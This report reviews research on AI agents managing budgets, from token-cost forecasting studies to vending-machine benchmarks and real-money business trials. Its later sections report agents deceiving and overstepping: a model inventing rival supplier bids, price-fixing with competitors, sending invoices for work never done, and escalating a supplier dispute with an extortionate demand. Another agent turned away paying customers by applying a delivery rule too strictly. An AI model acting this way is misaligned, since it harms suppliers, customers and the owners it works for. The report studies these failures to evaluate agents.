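
In Agent in a Bottle, GPT-5.6 Sol could check its remaining tokens at any time, yet in four runs it used them up without delivering an answer. To manage a budget, an agent has to predict how much of it the rest of a task will use, and change its plan if the prediction doesn't fit what is left. Researchers call this budget awareness. So far, agents have predicted their usage poorly, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether agents do better work when they can see their budget.

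### Why an agent's bill is hard to predict

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight models that each attempted the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified four times. An average task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a coding question that a model answers in one go.

The same agent's cost also varies between attempts. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in the extreme case thirty times as much. Even a forecaster who understood a task perfectly would therefore often misjudge its cost by a wide margin.

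The time a person would need for a task is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. About 7% of the tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. About 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

Using more tokens on the same task did not reliably improve results. Accuracy rose slightly from an agent's lowest-token run to its second lowest, then levelled off. In the high-token runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Agents also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that no model solved than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suspect that models can't reliably recognise tasks they can't solve.

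The researchers then asked the agents to forecast their own token use. An agent could inspect the code and run commands, but had to produce an estimate instead of a repair. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, so the estimates explained at most about 15% of the variation. All eight models tended to underestimate. Forecasting cost less than 6% as much as doing the tasks for GPT-5.2, but more than twice as much for two older Claude models.

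Forecasts improved with each generation of Claude Sonnet. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes a probe that uses little compute to predict how many tokens a new coding task will take, so the agent doesn't have to make the forecast itself.

### Scoring an estimate in the middle of a run

A forecast made at the start can't use what the agent learns along the way. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent, after each turn, either give a lower and an upper bound on what it still needs or declare that it can't finish within the budget. Lin and colleagues call this progressive interval estimation. The budget can be internal (the tokens the agent uses) or external (what its actions use up, such as money, time or storage space).

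Answering these questions during a run would use tokens and might change what the agent does, so the researchers first record a complete run without asking the agent for estimates. Then they replay the run to the same model up to a given turn, ask for an estimate, and compare it with what the rest of the run used.

If the run succeeded and the true remaining cost R lies between the two bounds, the score is

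1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / R

with a minimum of zero. Suppose a successful run used 2,000 tokens, 500 of them in the first turn, so that R is 1,500 after that turn.

| Estimate after the first turn | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 1,200 to 1,800 tokens | 1 − 600/1,500 = 0.6 |
| 1,000 to 1,400 tokens | 0, because the range misses 1,500 |
| 500 to 2,500 tokens | 0, because the range is wider than 1,500 |
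| Impossible | 0, because the run succeeded |

The estimates have to get narrower as the run goes on. With 200 tokens left to spend, a range 600 tokens wide would score zero even if it contained the right number. For a run that fails, the correct answer is "impossible", and the researchers separately measure how well agents distinguish such runs from successful ones.

A low score doesn't prove that an agent understands its own work poorly. Suppose the number of tokens it still needs is equally likely to be anywhere between 1,000 and 2,000, roughly the twofold spread that Bai and colleagues found between runs. The best range to give is about 1,300 to 2,000, which contains the true number 70% of the time but has an average score of only 0.4.

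### Five agents in four environments

Lin and colleagues tested five models in four environments. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes around a small grid, with a budget of 2,500 tokens. In Search-R1, it has 3,500 tokens to answer questions that require several searches. In SWE-bench, it repairs software. In Warehouse, it spends about five months of simulated time running a company that supplies electronics to five retailers. Warehouse uses real sales data and limits time, storage space and spending.

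On SWE-bench, a different model led on each measure.

| Model | Tasks solved | Predicting success or failure (F1) | Ranges containing the true cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 51.1% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 58.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 40.2% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 35.1% | 6.5% |

The F1 score rewards an agent for recognising both successes and failures and for avoiding false verdicts. If half the runs fail, an agent that always gives the same verdict scores 33.3%. In Warehouse, the researchers chose targets and limits so that half the runs would fall short, and Opus and Sonnet scored exactly 33.3% after the first turn. Over all turns, the five models scored between 61% and 67%, so they used some information from the run.

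In Warehouse, a simple rule that projects the average spending per turn forward often predicted total spending about as accurately as the agents did. If a company has spent $200,000 in the first four of 12 turns, the rule predicts another $400,000 for the remaining eight. The agents were usually better than the rule at predicting how much storage space they would use.

Lin and colleagues conclude that budget awareness is a separate skill from task ability, because the two correlate only weakly, at about 0.35. The paper is inconsistent about whether this figure refers to predicting success or to giving correct ranges. In its published results, success rates and the share of correct ranges correlate at about 0.44 across the 15 combinations of model and environment that have a success rate. Almost all of this correlation comes from Qwen3, which did poorly on both measures, and it is close to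 zero among the other four models.

That only tentatively supports the conclusion for strong models. The evidence comes from just five models, with 64 to 128 runs each, and pooling the environments can hide relationships within them. In Sokoban, for example, the two best players also gave the most reliable ranges. A buyer can infer that a high success rate doesn't guarantee good budget estimates, but not that the two skills are unrelated.

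### Late warnings

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, agents underestimated how much more of the budget they would use more often than they overestimated it. On runs that would fail, they still considered success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their verdicts changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Lin and colleagues calculated that if the harness stopped each run at the first "impossible", it would save 28% to 64% of the tokens that failed runs used, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings seem large given how late the warnings come. One likely reason is that the rule acts on the first warning, even if the agent would have withdrawn it a turn later.

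The savings don't include the cost of asking for the estimates, and they may not be worth the lost successes. Suppose 100 attempts cost $100, and stopping early saves $30 but loses four successes. Stopping early then pays off only if a success is worth less than $7.50. If an attempt costs about 3% of what a human would charge, as Ord's critic estimated, a $1 attempt replaces about $33 of human work, so the buyer should let the agent continue. Stopping early makes more sense when each further step uses something expensive, such as processor time or a company's cash.

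### What training can improve

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates in a simpler version of Sokoban. Before fine-tuning, only 25.5% of its judgments about whether a run would succeed were correct, which is worse than chance on a test set split evenly between successes and failures. After fine-tuning on correct answers, about 90% were correct. They infer that the model already had most of the ability and needed to learn how to express it.

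Estimating costs was harder to teach. The share of estimated ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good estimates. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model learned to answer "impossible" every time or gave answers in an invalid format.

The results also depended on the task. After training, the model's ranges contained the true cost 78.5% of the time in Warehouse but never on SWE-bench. Models trained in one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their reward in another. A company could probably train an agent to forecast costs for a job it does often, but that skill is unlikely to carry over to new work.

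### Why Nabi and colleagues needed a placebo

A good forecast is useful only if the agent acts on it. The program-repair experiment by Nabi and colleagues, which showed how much an undisclosed cap saves, mainly tested whether agents do better when they know about the cap.

In a factorial design with four conditions, the researchers independently varied whether the harness enforced a cap of 1,532 tokens and whether the prompt stated the cap. A fifth condition combined the cap with a placebo, a sentence of similar length, unrelated to budgets, saying that the task was one of a batch of automated program-repair evaluations. Each condition had 544 runs on the same programs.

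| Sentence in the prompt | Cap enforced | Solved | Tokens per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Budget | No | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Placebo | Yes | 60.7% | 992 |
| Budget | Yes | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Under the cap, stating the budget raised the model's success rate by 4.4 percentage points over a prompt with no extra sentence, but the placebo raised it by 7.2 points. Any change to a prompt can change what a model writes, and without the placebo, the 4.4-point gain would have seemed to show that knowing the budget helps. Compared with the placebo, stating the budget lowered the success rate by 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). The true effect could be zero or slightly harmful, but a substantial benefit is unlikely.

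Other versions did no better. The model's success rate was 58.0% with a countdown of the remaining tokens at every turn and 58.7% with an unrelated line in the same place. Telling the model to plan its work, or warning it that the attempt would end at the limit, didn't help either. With a tighter cap of 1,000 tokens, the model's success rate was 4.2 percentage points lower when it knew the budget than with the placebo.

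The results under the tighter cap also cast some doubt on the size of the placebo effect. With no extra sentence, the model solved 57.4% of the tasks with 1,000 tokens but only 53.5% with 1,532. A model that doesn't know about a cap can't react to it, so it should have solved at least as many tasks with the larger allowance. The 53.5% may be a few points too low by chance, in which case the placebo's 7.2-point benefit is overstated. The main comparison doesn't use the 53.5% figure.

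The twelvefold fall in tokens per solved task also depends on the safety ceiling for runs without the cap. With a ceiling of 20,000 tokens instead of 40,000, the measured saving would probably have been about half as large.

### A model that ignored its budget

When the prompt stated a budget of 1,532 tokens but the harness didn't enforce it, the model used an average of 9,281 tokens, about six times that amount. It reached the safety ceiling in 121 of the 544 runs, compared with 136 when the prompt didn't state a budget. The experiment therefore shows that this model made little use of the information, though a model that used it more might have benefited.

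The main model was a compressed open model with 30 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading systems. A second model, with four billion parameters, solved 11.1% of its tasks without a cap and none when capped, so information about the budget could hardly have helped.

The tasks also left the agent little to plan. In each, it had to repair one short function, and the cap allowed about two attempts. It didn't have to choose between tools or decide how much code to read. The harness tested a program every turn, so the agent couldn't lose a finished repair by forgetting to submit it. An agent with two hours to fix a large program has many more ways to use a budget well.

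### Results in favour of telling the agent

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* that budget information helped. After each tool call, their Budget Tracker shows the agent how many calls it has used and how many it has left. The table gives the tracker's results on software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), customer-service conversations for a shop (τ²-bench), and questions that require persistent web searches (BrowseComp).

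| Test | Limit on tool calls | Without tracker | With tracker | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 18.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 7.0 |
| τ²-bench | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | 7.7 |
| τ²-bench | 30 | 59.0% | 61.4% | 2.4 |
| τ²-bench | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | 4.2 |
| BrowseComp | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% | 2.5 |
| BrowseComp | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% | 2.0 |

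On BrowseComp, the agent with the tracker and ten calls per tool did about as well as the agent with 100 calls and no tracker, and cost 31% less. The tracker agent was more likely to read a page in full instead of running another search. But reacting to a budget can also be wasteful. In EcoAgent-Bench's budget sweep, agents spent more on the same questions when they had larger budgets.

Liu and colleagues also built a more elaborate system, BATS, which plans its searches and checks each answer before deciding whether to continue. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%. It cost about $1.10 per question, compared with $0.10 for the plain agent. But it also beat a majority vote over repeated runs of the plain agent at similar cost, so the extra spending doesn't explain the whole gain.

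### What could reconcile the results

Some of the tracker's benefit may be the kind of effect that Nabi and colleagues found with their placebo. Liu and colleagues had no placebo control, and their prompt includes advice on how to use the budget. For example, they tell a web-search agent to send three to five varied queries at once while more than 70% of its calls remain, and a single focused query when less than 30% remain. That advice might help even without a counter.

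The τ²-bench results support this suspicion. Without the tracker, the agent used fewer than seven calls on average, and raising the limit from 30 to 50 changed nothing. The agent wasn't short of calls, yet the tracker still added 4.2 points. The tracker may have encouraged the agent to be more thorough, but it can't have helped much by making the agent ration its calls.

On SWE-bench Verified, though, the agent used an average of 46 of its 50 calls, so the limit mattered. The tracker added 18.6 points, compared with seven when the limit was 70. If the information itself helps, its benefit should grow as the budget tightens, as it did here.

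Knowing when to submit could explain much of this gain. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) used the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, in which an agent must submit its work with an explicit command. The study added a count of the commands used because agents otherwise tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. An agent that knows it has three calls left can stop exploring and submit what it has. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, knowing when to submit could not help because the harness tested every program anyway.

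Evaluators can reduce the problem by changing the harness. According to *Scrouting* (2026), the official capped version of SWE-bench Pro limits each attempt to 50 model calls and $2 but doesn't tell the agent. When the agent reaches a limit, the harness submits its current edits. This preserves finished work, but the agent can't decide to make a quick repair while it still has time. Its score may therefore understate what it could do with the same budget if it knew about the limit.

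The type of resource probably matters too. An agent can count its remaining tool calls exactly, but it has to guess how many tokens its next step will use. Bai and colleagues found that such guesses are poor. For this reason, Nabi and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with a limit on turns.

Stronger models may also make better use of the information, especially if developers train them to. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that gives several recent Claude models an advisory token budget and a running countdown. Anthropic says the model uses the countdown to prioritise its work and finish gracefully, but this description doesn't show how much the feature improves results.

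A fairer test would give a strong agent a long task and a tight limit, with the same strategic advice in every condition. One group would see the true number of remaining calls, another would see an unrelated counter, and a third would see no counter. If the first group did best, the accurate count would be the reason. Running all three with and without automatic submission would show how much of the benefit came from submitting in time.

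### Leaving the budget to a planner

An agent may not have to manage the whole budget itself. In *On Time, Within Budget*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a separate program that assigns a model to each part of a job and sets how many attempts to run at once. It simulates many ways the work could go and picks the plan most likely to finish within both the budget and the deadline. After each round, it plans again based on which parts succeeded.

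A small example shows why the deadline matters. A job has two parts, the second of which can start only after the first succeeds. Each attempt costs $1 and succeeds half the time, and the budget is $4. If there is time for only two rounds of attempts, the best plan is to run two attempts at once on each part, which gives each part a 75% chance of success and the whole job 56%. With time for four rounds, the planner can run one attempt at a time and move on as soon as the first part succeeds. The chance of finishing rises to 69% on the same budget because no attempt is wasted on a part that has already succeeded.

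In tests on programming and mathematical proofs, the planner finished more jobs within their limits than the alternatives. The planner needs estimates of how often each model succeeds at each part of a job and how much text that model writes. A company that often does similar work can get these estimates from past runs, but it may have no relevant runs for a new kind of job. The planner also leaves some spending decisions to the agent. It can allocate budget for another repair attempt, but the agent still has to decide during that attempt whether to read one more file or start fixing the program.

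## Vending-Bench and Project Vend: running a business on limited cash

The planner by Wang, Liu and colleagues divides a fixed budget among the parts of one job. A shop's budget changes with every decision, because money spent on stock may come back with a profit or not at all. An agent usually gets a full token allowance for each benchmark task, even if it wasted half its tokens on the previous one. But if it wastes half its shop's cash, it can buy less stock, so it earns less and can buy less again the following week. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on agents that run vending machines at several sites, points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them.

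Suppose a shop earns 10% a week on its cash and pays a fixed fee of $14 a week. If it starts with c dollars, then after t weeks it has

140 + (c − 140) × 1.1^t

dollars. With exactly $140, its earnings just cover the fee.

| Starting cash | Cash after 20 weeks |
| --- | --- |
| $500 | $2,562 |
| $300 | $1,216 |
| $100 | none (the money runs out in week 14) |

If a shop starts with $500 and grows by 10% a week, a $200 mistake on the first day costs it about $1,350 by week 20, while the same mistake in week 20 costs $200. A $400 mistake on the first day ends the business, even though the shop still has $100 and sells its goods at a profit. No vending machine could grow this fast for long, since it would run out of slots and customers, but early losses also matter most in a real shop.

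### The first Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses. Their benchmark, *Vending-Bench* (2025), gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent can't pay for ten days in a row. Otherwise the run ends after 2,000 messages, typically about 25 million tokens.

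The agent can search the web, email wholesalers, and check its balance and storage room. A second agent stocks the machine, collects the cash and sets prices at the main agent's instruction. The main agent can also keep notes, which could be useful because the harness shows the model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each company. A formula simulates customer purchases, which fall as prices rise and vary with the weather, the season and the day of the week.

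The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which includes its cash, the money still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model ran five times. One person with no prior knowledge of the task did it once, for five hours, through a chat window. The table shows the human and seven of the nine models.

| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
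| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

The human's third place is a little misleading because o3-mini finished ahead mainly by running for more simulated days. The human gained $344 in 67 days, or about $5.10 a day. Judging by the published averages, o3-mini gained $407 in roughly 107 days, or $3.80 a day.

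Results also varied widely between runs of the same model. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs and o3-mini in four. Only one of these ten runs ended with more than $500 in cash, and it wasn't the one with the highest net worth. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from its storage room. The score counted this stock at full wholesale price, even though it might never sell and the agent couldn't use it to pay the daily fee.

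### Failures with money left

Most failed runs started with a small misunderstanding. A supplier gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. A person would check again later, but the agents often treated the error as a disaster.

In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, mistook the continuing $2 fee for theft, and tried to report it to the FBI. It still had $476 of its $500. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. Haiku gave a supplier one second to pay $30,926.50 over a $272.50 order that had in fact arrived. In its worst run, o3-mini stopped calling its tools in the correct format and could do nothing for about 1,300 messages.

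A shortage of cash did not cause these agents to fail. Full memory doesn't explain the failures well either, since Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the money available, but only for GPT-4o mini, a weak model. With $100 at the start, it sold far fewer units. With $2,500, it sold slightly more, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. With a daily fee of $5, every run ended before day 100, which is about how long $500 lasts without income. Removing the fee did not increase sales, because the agent often waited for the next day.

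### A simulated year

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance, so unsold stock no longer counts toward the score. The new version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Runs are also very long for an agent test. A slide from a 2026 talk by Petersson (AI Engineer, 2026) lists 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2 and at most 175 for the other benchmarks shown.

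Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* listed these leaders in September 2026, with averages over five runs.

| Model | Final balance |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 |

The best balance had almost doubled since early 2026, when, according to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 reached just over $8,000. Astra's lead over Opus 5 looks real, but the $245 gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 could easily be luck.

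Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times what Astra earned, but no human has done this in a measured run. The estimate assumes someone who studies early sales closely and concentrates on the best products. By this estimate, there is plenty of room for improvement, but an ordinary person might earn much less, as the one human in the first version did.

### Who pays for the tokens

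In the first Vending-Bench, the agent paid the $2 fee and the cost of its stock from its balance, but apparently not the cost of its own inference. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, 25 million tokens would cost $75. That would take most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's average profit of $94 but only a small part of Sonnet's $1,718.

It is less clear whether agents pay for inference in the second version. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a machine-written summary, reports that the instructions mention a price of $100 per million output tokens and that a run uses 60 to 100 million of them. At that price, tokens would cost the agent $6,000 to $10,000 a year, or $115 to $190 a week, compared with $14 a week for the machine. The published balances could already have this charge deducted, but a business with $500 would struggle to pay it in the first weeks. Until Andon Labs' accounting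 is clear, it is safer not to treat the balances as profit after inference costs.

Two tests with real money show how much this can matter. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on inference, and earned nothing. The average agent lost $51 on purchases alone and about $450 with inference included, which is more than its starting capital.

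In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent with unlimited tokens spent 24 hours trying to promote an existing iPhone app. Its cash fell by $99.50, but Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447. The cost of the agent's 320.7 million prompt tokens probably accounts for much of the difference.

Free inference can also make wasteful behaviour look profitable. If an agent uses a million tokens, costing $3, to negotiate a $2 discount, its cash balance improves by $2 but its owner loses $1. An agent that pays for its own tokens has to decide whether another hour of negotiation is worth the cost, and on a quiet day it might be right to do nothing.

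### Project Vend, phase one

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers in the company's chat system. Anthropic told Claudius it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler, so this phase tested how the agent dealt with real customers more than with real suppliers.

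Claudius lost money, and its biggest loss came from metal cubes, which became popular after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten one. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them, and offered them for less than it had paid. It also turned down easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

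Customers talked Claudius into many discounts, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. According to Anthropic, an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

A discount takes a much larger share of the profit than of the price. If an item costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, a 25% discount lowers the price to $2.25 and the profit from $1 to 25 cents. The shop then has to sell four times as many to make the same profit, and until it does, it has less money for new stock.

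### Phase two

The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering an item. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. This tended to raise prices and lengthen waits, but Anthropic considers it one of the most effective changes.

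The business became much more successful, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. It expanded to New York and London and added a second machine in San Francisco. Anthropic published charts of the profits and losses in both phases but didn't state a total.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour set targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the remaining amount by about $64. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of Seymour, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its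 weaknesses.

The improvement supports the view that better models will solve many of these problems, but the tools and procedures had also improved, and employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Claudius also still needed people to guard against its mistakes. It and Seymour were ready to agree on a fixed price for a future onion purchase until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. A human also had to approve purchases, which limited how much the agents could lose.

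Anthropic let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* run the setups from both phases in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the test started with $1,000, and the agent bought a PlayStation and live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the reporters got the agent to give away its whole stock, and the machine went bankrupt.

### Larger businesses and real losses

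Andon Labs has since run bigger experiments. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real vending machines with more than $14,000 in sales (not profit). By June 2026, the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafés, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

An agent based on Google's Gemini received $21,000 to open a café in Stockholm in April 2026. By mid-May, it had spent more than $16,000 and brought in $5,700 in sales, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Some of the money went on setting up the café, but the agent also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the agent's limited memory, which made it forget what it had already ordered. The unneeded orders used up cash that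 the café needed for bread, whereas in a simulation they would have lowered a score. Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with a GPT model. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* puts Gemini's loss at $6,000, but it may count the setup costs differently.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released in December 2026, lets agents choose their own business and trade with real money. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money, even without counting the cost of inference.

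| Model | Average loss per business | Sales in all five businesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | none |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11, for $697.91 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1, for $128 |

Astra came first because it spent little. It also turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too strictly. In a test this short, ranking agents by their balance favors those that spend little over those that try to build a business, though an owner might learn more from Fable's 11 sales than from Astra's smaller loss.

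Fable's main problem was that only about 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $940 more, before any extra costs of filling the orders. That is almost as much as Fable's total loss of $1,013. The test had no human comparison, and a human founder might also have lost money in the first 77 hours.

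### Whether simulated profit predicts real profit

So far, a high simulated balance has been a poor predictor of how much money an agent will make in a real business. GPT-5.6 Sol earned over $9,000 in Vending-Bench 2 but no new revenue in Bottleneck Labs' real-money test. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because one involved promoting an app for a day and the other running a simulated vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Astra leads the simulation, and its successor lost the least of the three models in the real-money test but sold nothing.

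The simulation was a better guide to some of the mistakes. Agents in the first Vending-Bench lost track of deliveries, much as the café's agent lost track of its orders. But the simulated customers could only buy or not buy, so the simulation could not show how easily Claudius would give in to requests for discounts. Vending-Bench 2 has customers who want refunds, which tests this a little, but it probably doesn't test how an agent responds to persistent pressure from a newsroom of reporters.

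### Objections to the simulation

Agents can also earn simulated money in ways that have little to do with managing cash well. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers while building its balance of $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models, but Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in them. Opus 4.8 still sometimes fixed prices with competitors, but a buyer might prefer it despite its lower score.

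A real shop that lies to its suppliers risks lawsuits and lost business for years, even though bluffing can also earn money in real negotiations. In Bottleneck Labs' test, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done. If some of them had paid, their payments would have counted as success under a score based on cash.

Five runs per model is also a small sample. If three of the five are profitable, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 15% and 95%. An average balance can also hide the risk of bankruptcy. Suppose an agent bets all its cash five times in a row, with a 60% chance each time of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing everything. Starting from $500, it ends with $1,244 on average but goes bankrupt in 92% of runs. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs failed alongside the average balance.

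A vending machine is also only one kind of business. Researchers have since built similar tests around online shops and a supermarket, as *AutoVend* notes, but these are still retail businesses. Some of the newer benchmarks trace gains and losses to particular decisions, which helps because a final balance can't show whether an agent overpaid for stock, set bad prices or forgot to refill the machine.

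Real shops avoid the problems of a simulated market, but an evaluator can't rerun the same week with a different model. ZenML describes Andon Labs' compromise, a "digital clone" that copies the state of a real business into a simulation. Several agents can then start with the same stock, debts and unanswered messages, but their customers are simulated from then on.
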